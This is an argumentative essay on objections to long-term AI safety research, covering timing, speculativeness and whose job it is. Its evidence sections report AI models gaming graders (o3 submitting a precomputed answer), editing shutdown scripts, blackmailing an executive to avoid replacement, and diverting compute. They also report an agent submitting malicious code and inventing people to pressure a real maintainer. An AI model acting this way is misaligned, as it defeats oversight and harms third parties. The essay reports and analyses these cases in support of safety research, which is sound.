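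Whether to start now depends on how quickly the easy gains run out. If the first few researchers find most of the important ideas, some researchers should start now in case AI arrives early. If the fiftieth researcher would contribute as much as the first, it is better to wait until each one can contribute three times as much.

### Why returns might diminish

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns. People have very little idea how hard AI safety is. Solving it might take 10 researcher-years, or 100, or 10,000. If the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, then going from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes 90 researcher-years instead of 9,000. The value of a little extra work is then proportional to 1/x, where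 x is the total work that people will do before they need the solution.

This claim reflects ignorance, and better knowledge could overturn it. If someone showed that no solution was possible with less than 50 units of work, the 15 units in the example would achieve nothing in the early case. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

He used it to compare research for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with research for a world where it arrives in the five decades after that. The value of an extra unit of work on either problem is p × n/r. Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant work done today will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, supplied guesses for the ratios. On the median guesses, the early case was 0.22 times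 as likely as the late one, and today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it. The late case would receive ten times as much work in all. Multiplying these gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the less likely, early case was about three times as valuable.

Most of that comes from the factor of ten. If AI is late, many other people will have worked on its safety by then, whereas if it is early, only people working now can help. Suppose, in the worked example, that if AI is late, other people will do the equivalent of 900 units of research whatever happens. The best amount to spend now then rises from 15 units to 60.

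The guesses varied so much that taking the lowest for every ratio gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and taking the highest gives 153. The people guessing also worked at an institute that Bostrom directed, and were unlikely to consider the early case negligible. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today attracts more work later, so that effort grows exponentially until people need it. This gave the opposite result, with work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable. He deliberately made the two models err in different directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The figures are too uncertain to show which case deserves more effort, but they make it hard to defend devoting no effort to the early case.

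He also noted that researchers might neglect early arrival even if they believed these numbers, because someone who gives it a 1% chance and prepares for it will, 99 times out of 100, look as if they wasted their career. Hanson also saw a risk that people who have heard many early warnings will have stopped listening by the time the danger is close. Researchers can reduce that risk by saying plainly that they are preparing for something they don't expect soon, though this is harder to do in a newspaper headline than in a technical report.

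### Research that survives a change of design

All of these models use one value of g for all early research, but later knowledge improves some kinds of research far more than others. For a proof about one particular program, g may be enormous, because the proof is worthless if nobody builds that program. It may be close to 1 for work on problems that nearly any capable machine would raise. With p still at 10% and g at 1.1, the best share to spend now rises to 100%.

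The research programme that Russell and colleagues published in 2015 includes some questions that depend on how AI is designed and others that apply to any design. Its question about how a machine can prove that its rewritten successor is safe assumes that machines will reason by formal proof. Much of that work is irrelevant to an AI system that learns from examples and can't state its reasons as a proof. But people will want to be able to stop any powerful machine, whether it runs on logical rules or a neural network. They will also need to keep hackers out of it and find out whether its aims match theirs.

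Even so, knowledge of a problem is more likely than a solution to remain useful when designs change. Knowing that a machine might gain control of its own score is useful for any system that learns from a score, but a method that prevents this in an Atari-playing program may not work in a household robot. Early researchers should therefore be more confident about their descriptions of what can go wrong than about their remedies.

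Trained people are more adaptable than either. A researcher who has spent five years looking for ways learning systems fail can do the same with a new design, so the nearsightedness Ord describes reduces the value of her skills less than that of her published results. This is a reason to teach students several methods and have them work on real systems. This adaptability also partly answers Hanson's objection to founding a field early, since a field can start small and change its subject. His objection would still hold if AI were a thousand years away, as nuclear war was in the year 1000.

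Some research is useful only if it is done early. A commenter on the reply to Etzioni pointed out that researchers were following many different paths towards human-level AI, and that some might lead to machines that are much easier to make safe. Researchers would need to identify those paths well before companies commit to one, because switching later would be hard.

Much of the economic and legal research can be done without knowing how future AI systems will be designed. Ng's bigger worry in 2015 was that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Economists don't need to know which algorithm replaced workers to study which kinds of retraining get them back into work.

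## The objection that it is speculative

Ng and Hanson objected to the timing of the research. Other critics doubt that it has a real subject and usually call it "speculative", by which they mean different things. Some think the concepts are empty, and some think supporters make up tiny probabilities and multiply them by enormous stakes. Others accept the concepts but find the arguments too loose to guide decisions about careers and money, or say that there are no data. The complaint about data was close to the truth in 2015, but no longer was by late 2026.

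### Whether the concepts mean anything

Lanier complained in 2014 that talk of AI added religion to a technical field. He objected that "AI" names both a set of techniques and a myth about creating a new kind of being, and that people who use one term for both can't tell which they are discussing. He had no objection to the techniques themselves. He had been chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition and similar work, a field he called "wonderfully useful". But he likened the supposed moment when machines surpass people to religious ideas about the end of days. He also accused technologists of "premature mystery reduction", or pretending to understand things that nobody yet does, such as how the brain represents most thoughts. People who argue that progress must soon reach its goal because it is accelerating don't know how far away the goal is.

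The point about distance is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. The resemblance to religion may explain why a belief spreads, but it doesn't affect whether the belief is true. In Wiener's example, the factory owner goes bankrupt even if no one thinks of the machine as a being.

Lanier also argued that the danger comes from the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world. Suppose somebody learns to print cheap drones that can kill people. Lanier thought it made no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a program sent them out, so he wanted society to control the drones and stop worrying about the program.

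This advice is sensible for drones, but it works less well when the actuator is something everyone already has, such as a screen, which nobody proposes to ban. Lanier himself worried in the same essay about programs that act only through a screen, recommending films, books and partners, because nobody can tell whether they measure people's tastes or manipulate them.

Pinker made a related complaint in his 2020 debate with Russell for the Future of Life Institute. He said that in much of the discussion, one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. He complained that writers imagine a machine ending war in the Middle East but don't explain what abilities this would take or what would count as a solution. He also denied that there is a single power called intelligence, of which a squirrel has some, a person has more, and a machine could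 have more still.

Russell agreed that there is no single scale but denied that he needed one. He said chimpanzees can learn 20-digit numbers far more easily than people can, yet don't have much of a chance against humans. One can make his point precise by calling one system more capable than another if it does at least as well at every task on a list and better at some. Neither a squirrel nor an octopus then ranks above the other, as Pinker would expect, but a machine that beats people at nearly everything on the list is clearly ahead of them.

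Russell also described how researchers might get there. A Go program sees the whole board, knows the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred moves. A general or a company director sees only part of the situation, has to learn many of the rules along the way, and makes plans that last for years. Researchers could remove the game's simplifications and look for ways to keep the decisions just as good. Russell called the result conceivable but didn't promise it.

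That is enough to give the word "superintelligence" a meaning, but Pinker's complaint still applies when the word is used in place of an explanation. For example, a very capable machine might not cure Alzheimer's disease quickly if the only way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to people for ten years.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Pinker also objected to the argument that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even an infinitesimal chance of it deserves attention. By that reasoning, he said, we should take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. He feared that clever people would spend their careers on such dangers instead of on climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

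In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" could be worth far more than a billion lives.

Such a calculation breaks down if the loss is infinite. Any chance above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so killer gerbils become as urgent as a danger with a one in ten chance. If the loss is finite but astronomical, the calculation gives an answer, but it depends on numbers that nobody can estimate. No one can tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from a chance of 10⁻²⁰, although the difference changes the result by a factor of 100,000. No one can say, either, whether studying killer gerbils is more likely to prevent the disaster or to cause it by giving somebody the idea.

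One way to check an argument for this weakness is to count only people alive today. The chances below and the figure of 10³⁰ future people are illustrative.

| Danger | Chance | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Expected loss with 10³⁰ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1% | 80 million | 10²⁸ |
| Killer gerbils | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 10¹⁵ |

Research that removed a thousandth of the AI risk would save 80,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. Unlike the case for gerbil research, the insurance argument in the 2015 paper holds without counting future people, provided that the risk really is somewhere near 1%.

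A critic may call that 1% invented, and it is certainly not a measurement. But a very low figure needs support too. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that anyone who argues for a low probability has to allow for a mistake in the argument:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

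Suppose a critic argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is at least one in 10,000. The same reasoning doesn't make a catastrophe caused by gerbils plausible. Even if a particular argument against it contains a mistake, no rodent has ever done anything like this and nobody is trying to produce one that will.

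Russell replied by asking whether Pinker would dismiss the concern if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of killer gerbils. Spending on something is evidence that it may happen, because people sometimes get what they pay for. Pinker answered that the money wasn't going into machines with a single goal and the power to kidnap people. He was right that investment makes capable machines more likely but doesn't show that they would do harm, and the argument depends on both claims.

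Russell was not relying on a tiny probability of disaster, but he said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the technology. That forecast can't be a reason to skip the research, because it assumes that somebody does it.

### Arguments too loose to act on

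Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the field to grow but thought its published arguments were not good enough. His 2018 talk to people in the effective altruism movement, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, began with a simple argument for working on AI. The argument was that the long-term future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI is likely to change it more than other technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

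He accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion, because a technology can be enormously important without giving anyone much power over how it turns out. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would still have a foreseeable effect today. It is hard to think of anything, and the same is true for electricity, steel and the wheel.

There are some examples on the other side. In 1993 the physics laboratory CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which helped keep the web open to everyone, as its inventor Tim Berners-Lee had intended. But that effect has lasted only decades, and Garfinkel was asking about much longer periods.

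He considered three ways work on AI might have lasting effects. It might prevent a war between great powers, but nobody had done enough research to know whether AI makes war more likely, and even a fairly large war might have little effect after a few centuries. It might influence decisions that become permanent, but few ever have, and it is hard to judge in advance which ones we would want to keep. Or it might prevent accidents, the subject of most of Bostrom's and Russell's arguments.

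He doubted the arguments about accidents for several reasons. Most of them predated the rise of deep learning, and they used vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and toy examples such as the paperclip machine. They often assumed that one system would suddenly leap ahead of all others, and that its makers would then give it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes capable while they train it. The arguments also emphasised how hard it is to write down what people want, but programs can learn from examples to do things that nobody can write down instructions for, such as recognising a face.

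In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel raised a further objection, to some writers' argument that a capable machine we build will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since there is only one way to have them all closed, but nobody should infer that airliners will fly with open windows. The outcome depends on the process that picks one design from the possible ones.

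This is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on counting possible goals. But aircraft makers close the windows because an open one is easy to notice. Training an AI system similarly removes the faults that its developers can detect, and may leave or even encourage the others. The only way to find out which faults survive is to examine trained systems.

Garfinkel said that if the whole case rested on a few recent blog posts, he wouldn't feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of funding or large numbers of career changes. He still thought AI safety stood "head and shoulders above" most areas, because it offered plausible ways to help and probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on it with the very long term in mind. These views are consistent because weak arguments can justify a field of a hundred researchers without justifying one of ten thousand, and some of the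 hundred can work on improving the arguments.

He also made a prediction. If AI improves gradually, people should see less serious versions of the safety problems before they see extreme ones.

### What researchers saw in 2025 and 2026

In 2015, researchers had only deduced that capable systems might tamper with their scores, resist being switched off or gather resources. They have since seen some form of each, although the quality of the evidence varies widely.

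METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents, gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks that a program marked automatically. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3 cheated to raise its score in about 30% of its attempts at AI research tasks, where it could see more of the marking program, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and submitted the answer that the marking program had already worked out. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

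METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds more than 100 other solutions that METR judged to be cheating. It also adds 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. The list excludes tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, so contrived scenarios can't explain its entries.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the shutdown program. In the first experiments, in 2025, o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models never or rarely interfered, but one did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

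Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the early results and attributed them to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. This is a good argument against the idea that the models had a survival instinct, but the 2015 argument assumed only that a machine tries to finish its task.

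Pinker had called it a fallacy to think that every intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that his phone doesn't resist when he drops it in the toilet and that a bee dies when it stings. He was right that self-protection isn't inevitable, as the models that never interfered also show. But unlike those models, a phone doesn't choose among actions to get a task done.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and the model may have treated it as a story. In a variant, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If the model were only playing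 along, one might expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was being tested.

The evidence that AI systems gather resources as a means to other goals is mostly anecdotal. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an experimental agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. The paper describes the episode but does not measure how often such things happened. The cryptocurrency also had no obvious use in ROME's tasks, so this is an odd example of gathering resources as a means.

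A better example comes from OpenAI, whose agents turned somebody else's wiki into a message board for sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to SiliconANGLE, they first managed to write to it on 24 May. When a moderator began deleting the messages in June, backup pages appeared. Some pages let the agents work out when their sessions were about to end, although knowing this is not the same as resisting shutdown.

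In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said the wiki incident was similar to cases of misalignment it had already published, including early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI had long treated misalignment largely as a research question, but it said in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE that this changed in 2026, when it began to see misalignment "cause new types of real-world impact".

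Outsiders learn about such cases partly through what companies are willing to publish. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

### The British test of July 2026

The most thoroughly studied case began as a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

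In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In the same test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. These accounts are a modest example of gathering resources as a means to an end.

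Lanier might say that the internet connection was the actuator and AISI should have controlled it. AISI has since decided to do that. But every agent in the test had the same connection, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within the rules, so the program mattered too.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) then investigated why it had happened. They went back to the point just before the attack, when the model was working from a written summary of its progress. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also asked the model directly about its situation.

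With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because of a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported continuing.

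This bears on Garfinkel's doubt about human preferences. He was right that a machine can learn what people want without anyone writing it down, since the model could identify the attack as wrong. But it didn't reliably act on that knowledge.

To find out whether the behaviour was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
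|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
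| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was difficult. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it received were fabricated.

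### What nobody has shown yet

These cases are small-scale evidence for the mechanisms that Russell and colleagues described. None shows an AI system that kept running after its operators seriously tried to stop it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and no agent in that test tried to break out of its isolated environment. The cases also don't clearly show a system gathering money, computers or influence for an aim that outlasts its task. AISI also gave four frontier models working as coding assistants the chance to sabotage safety research, and confirmed no case of sabotage.

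Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which its models had got into other people's systems without permission, and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the model probably had no opportunity to do this in most of those transcripts. In AISI's test, which the search did not include, the rate was nine in 43 when Mythos 5 had both internet access and a hard task. Neither figure is a good estimate for an office assistant with access to email.

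### How sceptics read the same evidence

The programmer Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had switched off the filters and connected hacking agents to the internet. AISI accepted part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The set-up also can't explain why, in the later simulations, one model attacked 60% of the time and others never did.

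A more general criticism came from inside AISI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked a clear theory, and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of AI and asked for proper control conditions. Their criticism applies well to stories such as the cryptocurrency mining, and also to collections such as Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, which invited the public to send in examples of misbehaving agents and gave awards to nine of 295 submissions. Such a collection can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Järviniemi and colleagues did compare the same model under different conditions, though they too depended heavily on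 what models wrote about their own reasons.

Philosophers have questioned the step from these incidents to a machine that seeks power over people. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards keeping those desires and keeping their options open, but not towards everything on Bostrom's list of things almost any agent would want, which includes resources. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He doubted that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. None of the systems in these experiments had such a chance, so their failure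 to seize power is weak evidence of what a system with that chance would do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University defend the broadest sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that if a robot ran red lights or stole in order to fetch paperclips quickly, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. A system would therefore have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

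On this view, AISI's incident went roughly as one would expect with a normal technology, because an alert maintainer rejected the code and the institute tightened its procedures. But testing a system in minor jobs first works only if it behaves the same way in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem to solve along the way. That problem will be hard if models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect some already do.

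Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research on AI's risks and to collect evidence of failures, because that would reduce the uncertainty. They object to drastic policies that treat the catastrophe as established, such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which they think would make society more fragile.

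## The objection that it is not the job of AI researchers

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI's risks, which leaves open who should do it. Some people agree that somebody should study the long-term effects of AI but deny that this is the job of the people who build it. Others object that the work distracts from harm AI is already causing.

### Whether AI techniques are neutral

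The case for leaving the subject to other professions has three premises:

1. AI techniques are neutral about purpose. A program that recognises faces can help the police find a lost child or a dissident.
2. Users choose the purpose, and lawmakers decide which purposes to allow.
3. AI researchers have no training in predicting effects on society, and nobody elected them to judge which effects are good.

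So researchers should get their systems to work and leave the effects to social scientists and parliaments.

This objection is closely related to what philosophers call the *value-free ideal*, the idea that scientists should keep social and political values out of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas for the view that scientists have tended to accept this ideal since the 1960s. An advantage of the ideal is accountability, since voters can remove a lawmaker who makes bad decisions about technology but not a computer scientist who does.

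Russell and colleagues agreed in 2015 that most AI techniques were neutral, and took this as a reason for the field to expand. The claim of neutrality is true of many techniques but much less true of finished systems. For example, a method for predicting what people will click on is neutral, but a website that uses it to choose what people read has a purpose, which someone at the company chose and the readers did not.

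The third premise is largely right about training, and Russell and colleagues wanted lawyers, political scientists and ethicists to help with the legal and ethical questions. But people without special training still have to think about the harm they might do. Price quotes Douglas's argument that "we want to hold scientists to the same standards as everyone else". A driver who speeds past a school is reckless even if he has never studied road accidents. By the same standard, a researcher is responsible for harm she could reasonably have foreseen. She may be unable to foresee effects that are decades away, so the argument supports long-term research only if she also has some duty to investigate them.

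### Choices that designers have to make

Collingridge warned that a technology is easiest to change before people depend on it. At that stage, often only its designers know the options. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a proposal dating from 2018, gives the example of crowdwork, in which websites pay people to do small tasks such as labelling pictures, often for less than the minimum wage. A parliament can outlaw low pay after such a system is built, but it can't redesign the system. A researcher designing a new one could have it estimate how long each task takes and refuse to post tasks that pay too little. She could also check that the system is still useful at the higher price.

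Russell and colleagues made a similar point about ethics. Deciding what good behaviour means for a machine requires knowing what engineers can build and how reliable it is. Suppose an ethicist wants a self-driving car to weigh everyone's interests before it swerves. If the calculation takes three seconds and the car has half a second, it needs a simpler rule, and someone who knows the software has to say which rules are possible.

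According to this argument, AI researchers have a limited job that nobody else can do. The argument doesn't apply to questions such as how to support people who lose their jobs to machines, because the answer hardly depends on how the machines work.

Someone can also know about a danger without having the authority to decide what to do about it. Price recounts the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". He and his fellow engineers knew things that the managers could not have worked out for themselves. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all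 seven of the crew died.

Price notes that AI differs in an important way because nobody has yet built the machines that people fear most, whereas Boisjoly's team had designed the system whose failure they predicted. AI researchers know more than anyone else about how such machines might work, but much less than Boisjoly knew about his seals.

These arguments support a weaker duty than the one Russell and colleagues assign to AI researchers, which is to "ensure" that the impact of AI is beneficial. A university researcher can't control what a company does with her results, but she can try to find out what might go wrong, warn the people who decide, and choose the safer design when the choice is hers. The profession can meet its duty without every researcher doing long-term research, just as a hospital needs only some of its doctors to study infections.

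### The proposal to review papers for harm

Hecht and colleagues, members of the Future of Computing Academy, wanted to make this duty routine. The academy was part of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. They complained that computer scientists describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harm, which is like medical researchers never mentioning side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers should require authors to discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and to support their claims with evidence.

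They did not want reviewers to reject papers for doing more harm than good, but they thought universities should hold it against researchers who keep choosing harmful projects, much as they do with plagiarists. They did think harm was a reason to deny a grant, because taxpayers shouldn't have to fund research that will hurt them.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict how people will use an idea. Hecht and colleagues answered that researchers already predict this when they promise benefits, and that some harms are easy to foresee. For example, it was obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could put many drivers out of work. Their appeal to consistency is sound, although a sceptic could be just as consistent by no longer promising benefits.

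Deciding which harms are "reasonable" to discuss is harder. As a first rule, Hecht and colleagues suggested authors should address any relevant harm that the media had covered widely. This is fair to authors, who can't claim they had no way of knowing about such harms. But it directs them towards harms that others have already noticed, when the purpose of long-term research is largely to find harms that haven't been noticed yet.

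### What authors wrote

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, became the first major venue to require every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. The organisers gave authors short and somewhat contradictory instructions. They said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

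Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. About a tenth of the papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The differences between subjects were large:

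| Subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harm. Ashurst and colleagues counted, per statement, an average of 4.6 words meaning roughly "positive" and 3.6 meaning roughly "negative". They admit that this measure is crude. An author who mentions that a method could help hospitals describes a benefit without using any such word.

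Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and identified their themes. Efficiency came up most often, in 30%, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% mentioned jobs. None of the eleven types of impact they list concerns losing control of AI, or any other effect specific to systems much more capable than those of 2020. The statements therefore dealt mostly with the near future.

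Some authors noticed risks that an outsider might have missed. One team warned that its algorithm, which could plan thousands of health interventions at once, might encourage people to replace community health workers with automated calls and texts. Another pointed out that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, so using them could widen differences in health. Others wrote that their work had no negative impacts. In 9% of the statements, authors said or implied that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 10%, they described their work as theoretical but still discussed what it might lead to.

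Both studies cite a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault that helps to explain the uneven quality. Most of the authors surveyed had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half less than one.

In 2021 the organisers dropped the compulsory statement, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The discussion could go anywhere in the paper but now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could use for results instead.

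The 2020 statements are poor evidence about the argument from design, because authors wrote them at the end of a project, after making the choices that mattered. Neither study could show whether anybody had changed a design, and Ashurst and colleagues thought one year with little guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea. The statements do show that most researchers won't think very carefully about society when the task takes an hour and brings them no reward. That is a reason to pay some people to do it properly, as with the GPT-3 paper, where some authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

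### Judging one's own work

Even researchers who take the job seriously may be the wrong people to judge the results of their own work. Someone who has spent five years on a system and owns shares in the company selling it has personal reasons to conclude that it is safe. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to write about small risks, or risks that don't threaten their employers.

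A third of the 2020 papers had authors from both universities and companies, and another 6% came from companies alone. At least one author on 16% of the papers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The opt-out rate was 7% for papers written entirely in companies, compared with 11% for those written entirely in universities. These rates are weak evidence of candor, because a company's communications department can also write a long statement.

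Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the charge to universities, describing academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". *Stochastic Parrots* is the popular name of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They wanted companies to bear the burden of making their products safe, but with other people having a say in the decisions, such as artists whose work the companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

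That division is sensible. A conflict of interest is a reason for somebody else to check the developers' work, but the checkers can't start without the developers' account of the system. Safety cases already work this way. Outside checkers also need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument, so some AI researchers will have to work for regulators, universities and charities that don't depend on the companies.

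People who warn about AI can have vested interests too. A researcher paid by a foundation concerned about superintelligence would find it awkward to conclude that the concern is unfounded.

### The dispute over present harms

Gebru and colleagues were replying to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Bengio and Musk. The letter cited Gebru and colleagues' paper *Stochastic Parrots* in support, and they objected.

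Gebru and colleagues argued that the institute had directed attention to hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and away from three existing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic text and images spreading prejudice and making it harder to know what was true, and a few people accumulating power. They blamed *longtermism*, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a very high priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

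Gebru and colleagues' claim that the letter addressed none of these harms was too strong. The letter warned about machine-made propaganda and proposed watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, a measure they also supported. But it proposed nothing to help the workers.

They also argued that talk of digital minds lets companies avoid blame, because it makes the machine sound responsible for what its builders did. This is a fair warning about language, but it doesn't count against the research, since people can study how a machine might fail and still blame its maker. Investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes partly to software, and nobody concluded that this cleared Boeing. Whether the minds are imaginary also makes little difference to the people an AI system affects. In the British test of July 2026, a real programmer had to deal with malicious code from an AI agent that nobody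 had told to attack him.

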